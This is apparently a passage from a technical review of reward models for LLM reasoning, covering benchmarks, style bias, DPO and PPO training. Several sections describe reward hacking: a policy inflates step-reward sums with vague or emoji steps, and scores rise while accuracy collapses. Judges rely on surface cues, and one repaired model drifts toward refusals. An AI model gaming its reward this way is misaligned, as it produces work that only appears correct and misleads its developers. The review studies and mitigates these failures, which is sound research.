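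Step scores can come from outcome labels alone if the reward model computes its score as a log-ratio of probabilities, as DPO does. The log-ratio for a whole solution is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps, so each step's log-ratio can serve as its score. This avoids the need to label each step, but the training data then has no labels to check the individual scores against.

Liu and colleagues conclude that step-trained reward models are often better at choosing among solutions or guiding a search if the labels are reliable. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can exploit noisy step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these scores may reward fluent but wrong solutions, and *VeriGate* (2026) treats the outcome check as more reliable than step scores.

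Checking the reasoning can still help when the final answer is checked too. In *PRIME* (2026), a large open model judged both whether a solution's reasoning was sound and whether its answer was right. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on both verdicts averaged 41.7 percent on the test problems, compared with 37.1 percent when only the answer counted, and a 14-billion-parameter policy gained 3.9 points. *PRIME* attributes this to rewarding fewer lucky guesses. That explanation fits poorly with the finding by Wang and colleagues that models rarely reach right answers on MATH-500 through invalid reasoning, though lucky answers may be more common on harder problems or with weaker policies.

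### Reward models that write out their reasoning

The reward models described so far output a number directly after reading the answer. Another kind writes an analysis before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three versions: one replies only "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct, one gives a verdict on each step, and one explains each verdict before giving it. Developers can use the probability such a model assigns to "Yes" as a graded score.

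A reward model that writes out its reasoning can redo a calculation, such as taking 80 percent of 50 in the shirt question. Liu and colleagues find that reasoning reward models usually beat scalar ones built from the same base model, especially at choosing among candidates, though the direct comparisons cover only some reasoning tasks. Scalar models also generalize less well to unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and answer formats. A reasoning reward model's accuracy depends closely on how well its base model solves problems, particularly in mathematics and programming, so better base models should produce more accurate reward models.

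Reinforcement learning can train a reward model on correctness labels by rewarding each correct verdict, as Shi and Jin did with their verifier. But a verdict has only two possible values, so a model that guesses still gets half the maximum reward on average when the data is balanced.

The main drawback is the amount of text the model must generate to judge answers. If each analysis takes 1,000 tokens, judging 64 candidates takes 64,000 tokens, whereas a scalar model only has to read the candidates. Using a scalar model first to pick the best eight would cut that to 8,000.

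### One model that solves and verifies

Training a model to judge solutions might make it better at solving problems, and vice versa, if both tasks require the same skills. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both directions with three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right, both using GRPO for 1,000 steps. The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, their accuracy in judging another model's solutions, and the average length of their own solutions.

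| Model size | Trained to | Solving | Judging | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 46.0% | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | Judge | 21.7% | 62.3% | 1,227 |
| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 55.2% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Judge | 29.5% | 65.7% | 1,936 |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 68.8% | 4,458 |
| 7B | Judge | 38.4% | 69.5% | 1,152 |

Training to solve problems did little to improve judging in the two smaller models, and the 3-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy fell below the 59.8 percent it had scored before training. Training to judge produced about the same solving accuracy on average as training to solve, with shorter solutions, but results differed by benchmark. The copy of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge solved more AIME 2024 problems than the copy trained to solve (19.4 percent against 16.3) but fewer AIME 2025 problems (11.7 percent against 18.1).

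Alternating between the two tasks gave averages of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent for the three model sizes, better than training only to solve. Mixing both tasks into every training step was less effective and lowered the largest model's average to 37.2 percent.

These results differ from V-STaR, where learning to judge solutions made the model worse at solving problems. The training methods probably explain the difference. V-STaR changed the probabilities of whole solutions, and the model uses those same probabilities to write solutions. Chen and colleagues rewarded written judgments, and producing these may train reasoning that also helps the model solve problems.

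Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch but not for each question, so the models could have gained some judging accuracy by recognising hard problems. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question would test this. They also tested only small models, and only on mathematics, and don't know whether the effect holds for larger models.

### Matching the method to the labels

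| Available data | Suitable training |
|---|---|
| Correctness pairs, with success rates unknown | Bradley-Terry loss |
| Every sampled answer labelled, in natural proportions | Classification, especially if the system must be able to decline |
| Correctness pairs mixed with general preferences | Bradley-Terry on everything, absolute terms only on the correctness pairs |
| Many outcome labels and a few step labels | Train on outcomes first, then on steps |
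| Many reliable step labels | Step classification, mainly for choosing among solutions |
| Reliable labels, a capable base model and a generous budget for judging | Reasoning reward model trained on its verdicts |

A developer with an answer key and a few thousand problems could reasonably start with the simplest option, a scalar reward model trained on outcome labels. Step labels are worth collecting mainly when faulty reasoning often reaches the correct answer, or when experts must read the solutions anyway, since finding the first mistake takes them little more effort than judging the whole solution.

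### How overfitting shows

A reward model that has memorised the answers to its training questions gives high scores to solutions that end in those answers, whatever their reasoning. If the shirt question was in the training data, we can test for this by changing the sale price from 40 to 60 dollars, which makes the correct answer 75. A model that still scores solutions ending in 50 highest has memorised the old answer rather than learned the method.

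Cobbe and colleagues saw a form of this when their reward model made one prediction per solution and soon showed signs of overfitting. A version that predicted correctness after every token learned more slowly but eventually performed better, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the one-prediction version performed about as well.

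Overfitting can also appear in the loss before it affects the ranking. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, always with a score gap of 2. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is 0.33. If further training widens every gap to 6 without changing the order, accuracy stays at 90 percent but the loss rises to 0.60, because the ten misranked pairs are now wrong by a wider margin. Best-of-N would return the same answers, but a policy trained on the wider scores would move further toward the wrong ones. Uesato and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the version with the lowest validation loss.

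A third sign is that accuracy falls as the reward model chooses from more candidates. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the model scored highly. More training data of the same kind may not remove these errors, but labelling the solutions that caused them provides the most useful pairs for the next round of training.

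## Testing whether the reward model tracks correctness

A reward model can rely on style and still rank almost every held-out pair from its own dataset correctly, because those pairs contain the same stylistic cues as the training pairs. Before using the model to train a policy, developers need to test it on answers from other sources, including some pairs in which the incorrect answer has the style typical of correct answers in the training data.

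### RM-Bench and its nine comparisons

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

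RM-Bench has about 1,300 questions on chat, safety, mathematics and code. For each mathematics and code question, it pairs a correct GPT-4o answer with an incorrect one, chosen from several samples that were checked against an answer key or unit tests. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people confirmed the results. Except in part of the safety set, the same model wrote both answers, so a reward model can't raise its score by recognising which answer came from a stronger model.

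GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, which gave three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The table shows the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's score for a reward model that adds 0.5 for correctness and 1.0 for each step up in polish.

| Correct answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against Markdown wrong answer |
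|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Detailed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The normal score averages the three comparisons on the diagonal, where the two answers have the same style. The easy score averages the three below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more polished, and the hard score averages the three above it, where the wrong answer is more polished. This reward model scores 100 percent on easy and normal pairs and 0 on hard pairs, for an average of 67. A reward model that detected only style would score 100 percent on easy pairs, 50 on normal pairs and 0 on hard pairs.

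| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard design | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge design | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |

Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, the Skywork model had the best average score. On hard mathematics pairs, where the correct answer is written more plainly than the incorrect one, it chose the correct answer only 28.4 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Eurus did worse than Skywork on hard pairs overall, even though its training data included 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the correct answer is the plainer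 one, so a high score on hard pairs alone doesn't show that a reward model recognises correctness.

The last two rows come from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), which changed how a reward model combines its internal representations into a score. The new design raised the small Phi model's average by 1.8 points but lowered its hard score by 13.6. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the version more often misled by style.

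Recent averages are higher, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, reaching 82.6. But style still misleads some judges that don't write out their reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper service that returns only a verdict and probabilities. JEV scored within three points of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary preference pairs, but 13.5 points below it on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate.

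RM-Bench's nine comparisons for each prompt need to stay together, because a sample that separates them can lose the benchmark's balance of styles. In the full set, each style appears equally often among the preferred and rejected answers, so style can't predict the label. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness, and then fitted weights for those qualities to each benchmark's labels. On its sample of RM-Bench pairs, this raised the accuracy of Kimi-K3, a very large open model, from 83.6 to 99.7 percent. The paper attributes the near-perfect results to clear style differences between the answers.

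### JudgeBench, PPE and RewardBench 2

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turns difficult existing questions into pairs of answers, only one of which is objectively correct. The main set has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders, which exposes any preference for one position. In 2024 GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing, and reward models scored 59 to 64 percent, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). With 350 pairs, the margin of error at 60 percent is about 5 points either way, so these scores hardly distinguish the reward models from one another. Scores have since spread out. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 73.4 percent, and Kimi-K3 got 93.5 percent on the pairs that Cao and colleagues held out.

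The correctness part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes closest to best-of-N. It uses five sets of questions with checkable answers: MATH, two hard multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), programming problems (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can verify (IFEval). The reward model picks from many sampled answers to each question. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy against the number of candidates and shows that it levels off or falls for some reward models as that number grows.

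RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether the reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Its six parts cover factuality, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety, staying focused on the question, and ties between acceptable answers.

It is less clear which of these scores predicts a policy's accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of policies trained with PPO against the same reward models, on math, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. However, they had only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.51).

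*Diffusion Reward Models* includes another small comparison of three reward models, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The last column gives the policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 62.9 | 61.1 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 73.6 |
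| DRM-Multi | 65.6 | 63.8 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 74.8 |

Only JudgeBench ranks the reward models in the same order as the policies, and that match could be chance. Three models have six possible orders, so if the four tests ranked them independently at random, at least one would match 52 percent of the time. MT-Bench also doesn't measure reasoning accuracy. Benchmark scores like these are better for rejecting a bad reward model than for choosing between two good ones.

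### Surface cues in the benchmark itself

A reward model can also score well by relying on surface cues in the benchmark that predict the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such cues automatically. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed surface features, each written as short code that detects it. The researchers kept a feature only if it predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another.

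| Part of RewardBench 2 | Feature | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answers | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Preferred answers | 2.83 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

The odds ratio compares the odds that an answer is preferred with and without the feature. In the factuality part, 47 percent of answers with headers were preferred, compared with about 24 percent of answers without them, which gives an odds ratio of 2.83. In mathematics, 86 percent of answers with the didactic opening were preferred.

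These figures describe the dataset, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses the cues. A feature could also count as a cue even if it appeared in only five answers, so the mathematics result may depend on a handful of answers. In their experiments on other tasks, neither of two text classifiers used a cue with an odds ratio of 10. A developer can find out whether a particular reward model uses the cues by deleting the opening phrase or the headers and scoring the answers again. If accuracy on that part of the dataset drops, the original score partly measured the model's use of the cue.

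### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges that write out their reasons can be checked more directly. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen language models acted as judges and listed their five main reasons for preferring one answer, and another model matched these one to one with the experts' points. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it recovers.

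In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 chose the same answer as the experts because the other one exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. It also flagged a missing phrase, so its reasons covered three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer, but its reasons were that the text had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji, which matched none of the experts' points. Across the dataset, the two models agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, which measures how well a model's reasons match the experts', was almost 50 percent lower. Even the best judges reached only about 0.4 on this measure.

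Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The evidence shows that the judge relied on superficial cues, not that it tried to deceive, although the paper calls this deceptive alignment.

A reason that the experts didn't give may still be valid. The method also can't test a scalar reward model, which gives no reasons. Developers can test a scalar model by changing one thing in a solution at a time and comparing the scores. Correcting the arithmetic in a wrong solution to the shirt problem should raise its score a lot, while making the tone warmer should barely change it.

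### Why average pair accuracy is not enough

Suppose a policy writes 64 answers to a question, 19 right and 45 wrong. Each wrong answer has an independent 1 percent chance of outscoring every right answer, and otherwise scores below all of them. The reward model then correctly ranks, on average, 99 percent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But best-of-64 picks a wrong answer if even one of the 45 outscores the right ones, which happens about 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁵).

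| Answers sampled | Wrong answers among them | Chance of picking a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 10% |
| 64 | 45 | 36% |
| 256 | 179 | 83% |

Another reward model could have the same 99 percent pair accuracy and never pick a wrong answer, if all its mistakes involved the lowest-scoring right answer. Pair accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, while best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest.

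The 1 percent chance would have to fall to about 0.11 percent to bring the failure rate at 64 samples below 5 percent. Confirming such a low rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,600 independent wrong answers without a single failure. But real errors are often not independent. If all the wrong answers to a question share a flaw that the reward model misses, the failures are concentrated in fewer questions. Developers should therefore measure selection directly, by running best-of-N on questions with an answer key at the N they plan to use.

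### Repairing a reward model that fails

If a reward model does well on matched styles and badly on reversed ones, reweighting its training data may help. In *Patterning in Practice*, described earlier, Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 training pairs for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. They chose weights to raise the loss on RM-Bench's easy pairs and lower it on the hard ones.

| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After |
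|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Hard, chat only | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Hard, mathematics only | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Hard, code only | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Normal, mathematics only | 60.6 | 58.4 |

The repair weakened the model's preference for long answers but didn't make it better at finding errors. When answers were matched in style, its accuracy on mathematics fell slightly. The gain on hard pairs isn't independent evidence, because the repair's target came from RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, which the researchers also used when choosing settings, accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.0 percent.

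The worst side effect appeared on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. Accuracy on the easy version of these pairs fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. SteerRM, which suppresses internal features linked to Markdown without retraining, shows a similar trade-off. In the best result from its main set-up, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on hard pairs, fell by 5.5 points on easy pairs, and barely changed on normal pairs.

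About 5 percent of the pairs in the Gemma experiment received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. If the pairs are labeled by correctness, a swap would teach the model that the wrong answer is better, so dropping the negatively weighted pairs would be safer.

A judge that fails when answers match in style may detect errors better if it is also rewarded for its reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched those of experts. A Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 82.0 percent on JudgeBench and 87.1 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 75.7 and 84.9 percent when it was rewarded for verdicts alone. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The method requires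 explanations written by people, which most preference datasets lack.

Reweighting a judge's separate judgments of clarity, correctness and other qualities takes fewer resources, and it raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent across the 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested. But it lowered Kimi-K3's JudgeBench accuracy from 93.5 to 80.5 percent. Reweighting also can't correct a mistaken judgment about correctness. When two judges chose different answers, they agreed on which one had the more correct final answer only 66 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for which was more harmful.

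Developers can also send pairs to a stronger judge when the first judge's confidence is low. On 570 new pairs from PPE and JudgeBench, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Li and colleagues then sent GPT-6 the 74 percent of pairs on which JEV's confidence was low. This combination matched GPT-6's accuracy and cost a quarter less than using GPT-6 alone. JEV's confidence predicted its errors less well when style favoured the wrong answer, so the method works least well on the kind of error that RM-Bench's hard pairs test for.

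### A checklist before training the policy

Each test needs questions with a reliable answer key, because errors in the key can make a good reward model look bad. RM-Bench can supply the pairs in which both answers are wrong, since it has three versions of every wrong answer, although its standard scores never compare those versions with one another.

| Test | What to compare | What to look for | If it fails |
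|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-style pairs | A right and a wrong answer of similar length and format | The right answer scores higher in nearly all pairs, in every subject | Improve the labels, use a stronger base model or add written reasoning |
| Reversed-style pairs | A plain right answer and a polished wrong one, then the reverse | Accuracy close to the matched-style result in both directions | Reweight the data or add the missing combinations of style and correctness |
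| Both-wrong pairs | Plain and polished versions of the same wrong answer | Neither style wins consistently, and the gap is small next to the gap between right and wrong | Add ties to the training data |
| Fresh policy samples | The top-scoring answer among N new samples from the current policy | More accurate than a majority vote, with no decline as N grows | Label the wrong answers that scored highest and train again |
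| Unseen subjects | The same four tests in a subject that the training data left out | Only a small drop in accuracy | Add pairs from that subject or don't use the reward model there |

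## Using the reward model to raise the policy's accuracy

A reward model that tracks correctness can raise accuracy by choosing among the policy's answers or by supplying the score for reinforcement learning. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Each method fails differently, so developers need to watch for different warning signs with each.

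| Method | What changes | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among N samples | Which answer the user sees; the policy stays the same | N samples for every question, for as long as the system runs | Accuracy levels off or falls as N grows |
| Reinforcement learning against the score | The probabilities of all the policy's answers, including kinds that nobody labelled | Sampling and scoring throughout training | The average score keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls |
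| Training on the pairs | The probabilities of the paired answers and of similar ones | Labelling enough pairs, and new ones for each round | The loss falls while correct answers become less likely |

### How the same flaw affects selection and training

In the earlier example of reward hacking, the reward model gives right answers 1 and nearly all wrong answers 0, but gives 5 to an odd kind of wrong answer that the policy rarely produces. The KL formula shows what happens as the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from its starting point:

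| β | Average score | Accuracy | Share of odd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.31 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 41% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 49% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 1.93 | 43% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 9% | 88% |

The score rises in every row, but accuracy peaks and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The drop doesn't show in the score, so the developer has to test the policy during the run on questions with an answer key and stop training when accuracy falls.

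Best-of-N with the same reward model does much better when N is small. It returns a wrong answer if any of the N samples is an odd one, or if none is right. It is right 98 percent of the time with 16 samples and 94 percent with 64, but only 37 percent with 1,000, because that many samples will probably include an odd one. A reward model can therefore be good enough to choose among a few samples but still be unsafe to train against.

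### Choosing among samples

Cobbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that using verifiers to select answers could raise accuracy on grade-school problems. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did the same with a reward model trained on a much larger dataset. It contained 618,000 mathematics problems in English and Chinese, with six answers to each, which they marked as correct or incorrect by checking the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on seven English benchmarks.

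| Policy size | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | Reward model's choice of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| 72B | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

These policies had already been trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, so using it to select answers added accuracy on top of training. But its lead over a majority vote, which needs no reward model, shrank from 3.9 points for the smallest policy to 0.6 for the largest. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the answers it selected from the 72B policy were right 80.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent for a single answer and 84.9 percent for the vote. When the policy could run Python code, the selected answers were right 90.0 percent of the time on the same questions, 5 points above the vote. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward model substantially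 outperforms voting almost everywhere, but this fits their smaller policies better than their largest one.

### Training directly on correctness pairs

Training on correctness pairs has had mixed results. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on PRM800K pairs improved reasoning slightly, while Yuan and colleagues found that DPO on the much larger UltraInteract set lowered their policy's average score. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got far larger gains in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by changing the loss and repeating the process.

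Their policy was Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. It wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key. From these solutions, the researchers formed 10 correctness pairs per problem, using the human-written solution as the chosen one if the policy had found none. They trained the policy on the pairs, then had the new policy write the solutions for the next round. The loss was:

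loss = DPO loss − α × log new(chosen) / length(chosen)

The second term falls as the policy makes the correct solution more probable. Pang and colleagues set α to 1. After one round, the results were:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the policy's own correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on the pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
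| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Ordinary DPO did worse on GSM8K because the correct solutions lost probability during training, as they did with UltraInteract. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two solutions' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of a correct solution by 10 and that of a wrong one by 30. The gap is then 20 and the loss is 0.13. The loss would be the same if the correct solution's log-probability had risen by 5 and the wrong one's had fallen by 15. But in the first case the correct solution has become 22,000 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to solutions outside the pair, which may also be wrong. The likelihood term penalises the first outcome more than the second.

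Imitating correct solutions raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share most of their wording. Adding the wrong solutions as rejected answers raised accuracy by 8 points on GSM8K but by less than 1 point on MATH. The MATH gain could be due to chance, even with 5,000 test questions.

GSM8K accuracy was 73.1 percent after the first round, then 78.0, 81.1 and 81.6 percent after the next three. After three rounds, accuracy reached 86.7 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 20.8 percent on MATH. Fresh samples mattered more than extra pairs. Doubling the pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy to only 74.8 percent, compared with 78.0 percent after a second round. The gains shrank as the policy made fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Challenge,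 the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

The likelihood term has since become a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for it in TRL, an open-source training library, and explains that DPO alone teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones without ensuring it can write the good ones. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, cites work up to 2025 that also improved reasoning through repeated rounds of DPO. Pang and colleagues caution that their pairs came mostly from the policy itself, and they don't know whether the term is necessary for pairs from other models. Their method also requires an answer key. A reward model could rank the samples on questions without a key, but its mistakes would become training labels.

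### What a reward model adds to a checker

When a program can check every training answer, a reward model helps training only if it supplies something the checker misses. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* by using PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Every run rewarded correct final answers. Some runs added an outcome reward model's score, and others added a step reward model's scores. Both reward models started from the same 1.5B model as the policy.

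| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Correct answer and step reward model | 11.16% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.30% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.68% |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The outcome reward model made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it estimates whether an answer is correct, which the checker already determines exactly. The finding may not hold for larger models. When Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, training against an outcome-trained reward model led to fewer wrong answers than rewarding correct answers directly.

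The step reward model severely damaged the policy. The 11.16 percent figure was measured after the first pass through the data, and the policy got worse in later passes. It had learned to increase its reward by writing more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote vague steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9, then added steps that were just one word or an emoji. Those scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the policy received the sum of all the scores, so even a poor step increased its reward. The scores for this one solution added up to 146, while a correct answer earned a reward of 5 in the full training runs.

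The step labels probably contributed to the problem. A step counted as correct if any of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. A step such as "Understand pattern" doesn't change the chance of success, so this test can't identify it as useless.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes, both of which stop the total from growing with the number of steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero:

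step reward = min(score − η, 0)

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets no reward and the one before it gets its full score. The rewards therefore add up to the first step's score.

For example, suppose a three-step solution to the shirt problem has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the policy then adds ten empty steps that score 0.9 each. With η at 0.85, the totals are:

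| Step reward | Three steps | With ten empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Clip | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clip also penalizes low-scoring padding, so an emoji step that scores 0.15 would lose 0.7. Delta rewards good steps throughout the solution, not only the first, because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point on, and these add up to the step's own score plus any reward for a correct answer. A good step therefore earns more than a bad one, and padding after it earns nothing.

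With both fixes, the policy scored 0.86 points higher than with correctness alone. That gain on a single model could be chance, but step scores with both fixes also helped on nearly every measure across six models of up to 7 billion parameters. The benefit was small for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. Its MATH accuracy when giving its most probable answer rose only from 83.30 to 83.38 percent.

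### Mixing the two signals in Qwen2.5-Math

Yang and colleagues combined a checker with a reward model so that the reward model could never overrule the checker. With v equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

reward = σ(0.5 × score) + v − 1

Correct answers receive a reward between 0 and 1, and wrong answers receive one between −1 and 0. If the reward model gives a score of 3 to a polished solution with the wrong answer, 48, and a score of 1 to a terse solution with the correct answer, 50, the polished solution receives a reward of −0.18 and the terse one receives 0.62. The score therefore affects the ranking only between two correct answers or between two wrong ones.

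This still lets the reward model alone determine what the policy learns whenever all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because GRPO magnifies whatever differences in score remain. All-wrong groups were rare at the start because Yang and colleagues kept only the 66,000 questions that earlier versions of the policy had answered correctly in 2 to 5 of 8 attempts, and trained on groups of 32 samples. If a policy solves a question 25 percent of the time, all 32 samples will be wrong about once in 10,000 groups. But all-right groups become common as training succeeds. At 98 percent accuracy on a question, about half the groups contain no wrong answer. From those groups, the policy learns only to produce the correct solutions that the reward model scores higher, which might reason more clearly or might just be longer or more polished.

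The published benchmark results are for the finished models, so they don't separate the reward model's contribution to training from the checker's. The closest test is by Gao and colleagues, who based their outcome reward on this method and found no gain, but they used a much smaller reward model and a different formula.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 left the reward model out

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using a learned reward on reasoning tasks: the risk of reward hacking, the computation needed to retrain the reward model, and the complexity that retraining adds. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained using only rules for correct answers and format, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run lasted 10,400 steps, which would have given the policy a long time to find a reward model's weak points. The result shows that a learned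 reward isn't necessary for large gains where answers are easy to check, though it doesn't show how well a carefully bounded one would have done.

DeepSeek did use preferences to train the final R1 model, but it limited their role. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs from questions that didn't involve reasoning, with chosen and rejected answers of similar length. The reward model scored only the final reply, to reduce interference with the reasoning that came before. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

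### Evidence for a judge that reasons

More recent evidence favours learned rewards, if the reward model can reason. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents RLLM, a method from Meta in which the reward model is a judge that writes out its reasoning.

To train the judge, they chose problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably compare, such as equations and matrices. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them correct or incorrect. This produced a balanced set of 18,774 examples. They then trained Qwen3-32B as the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matched the label. In the second stage, the judge supplied the reward for training the policy on 3,000 problems of the same kind. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics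 competitions.

| Source of reward | Sees the reference answer | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Athene-RM-8B, scalar | No | 29.8% |
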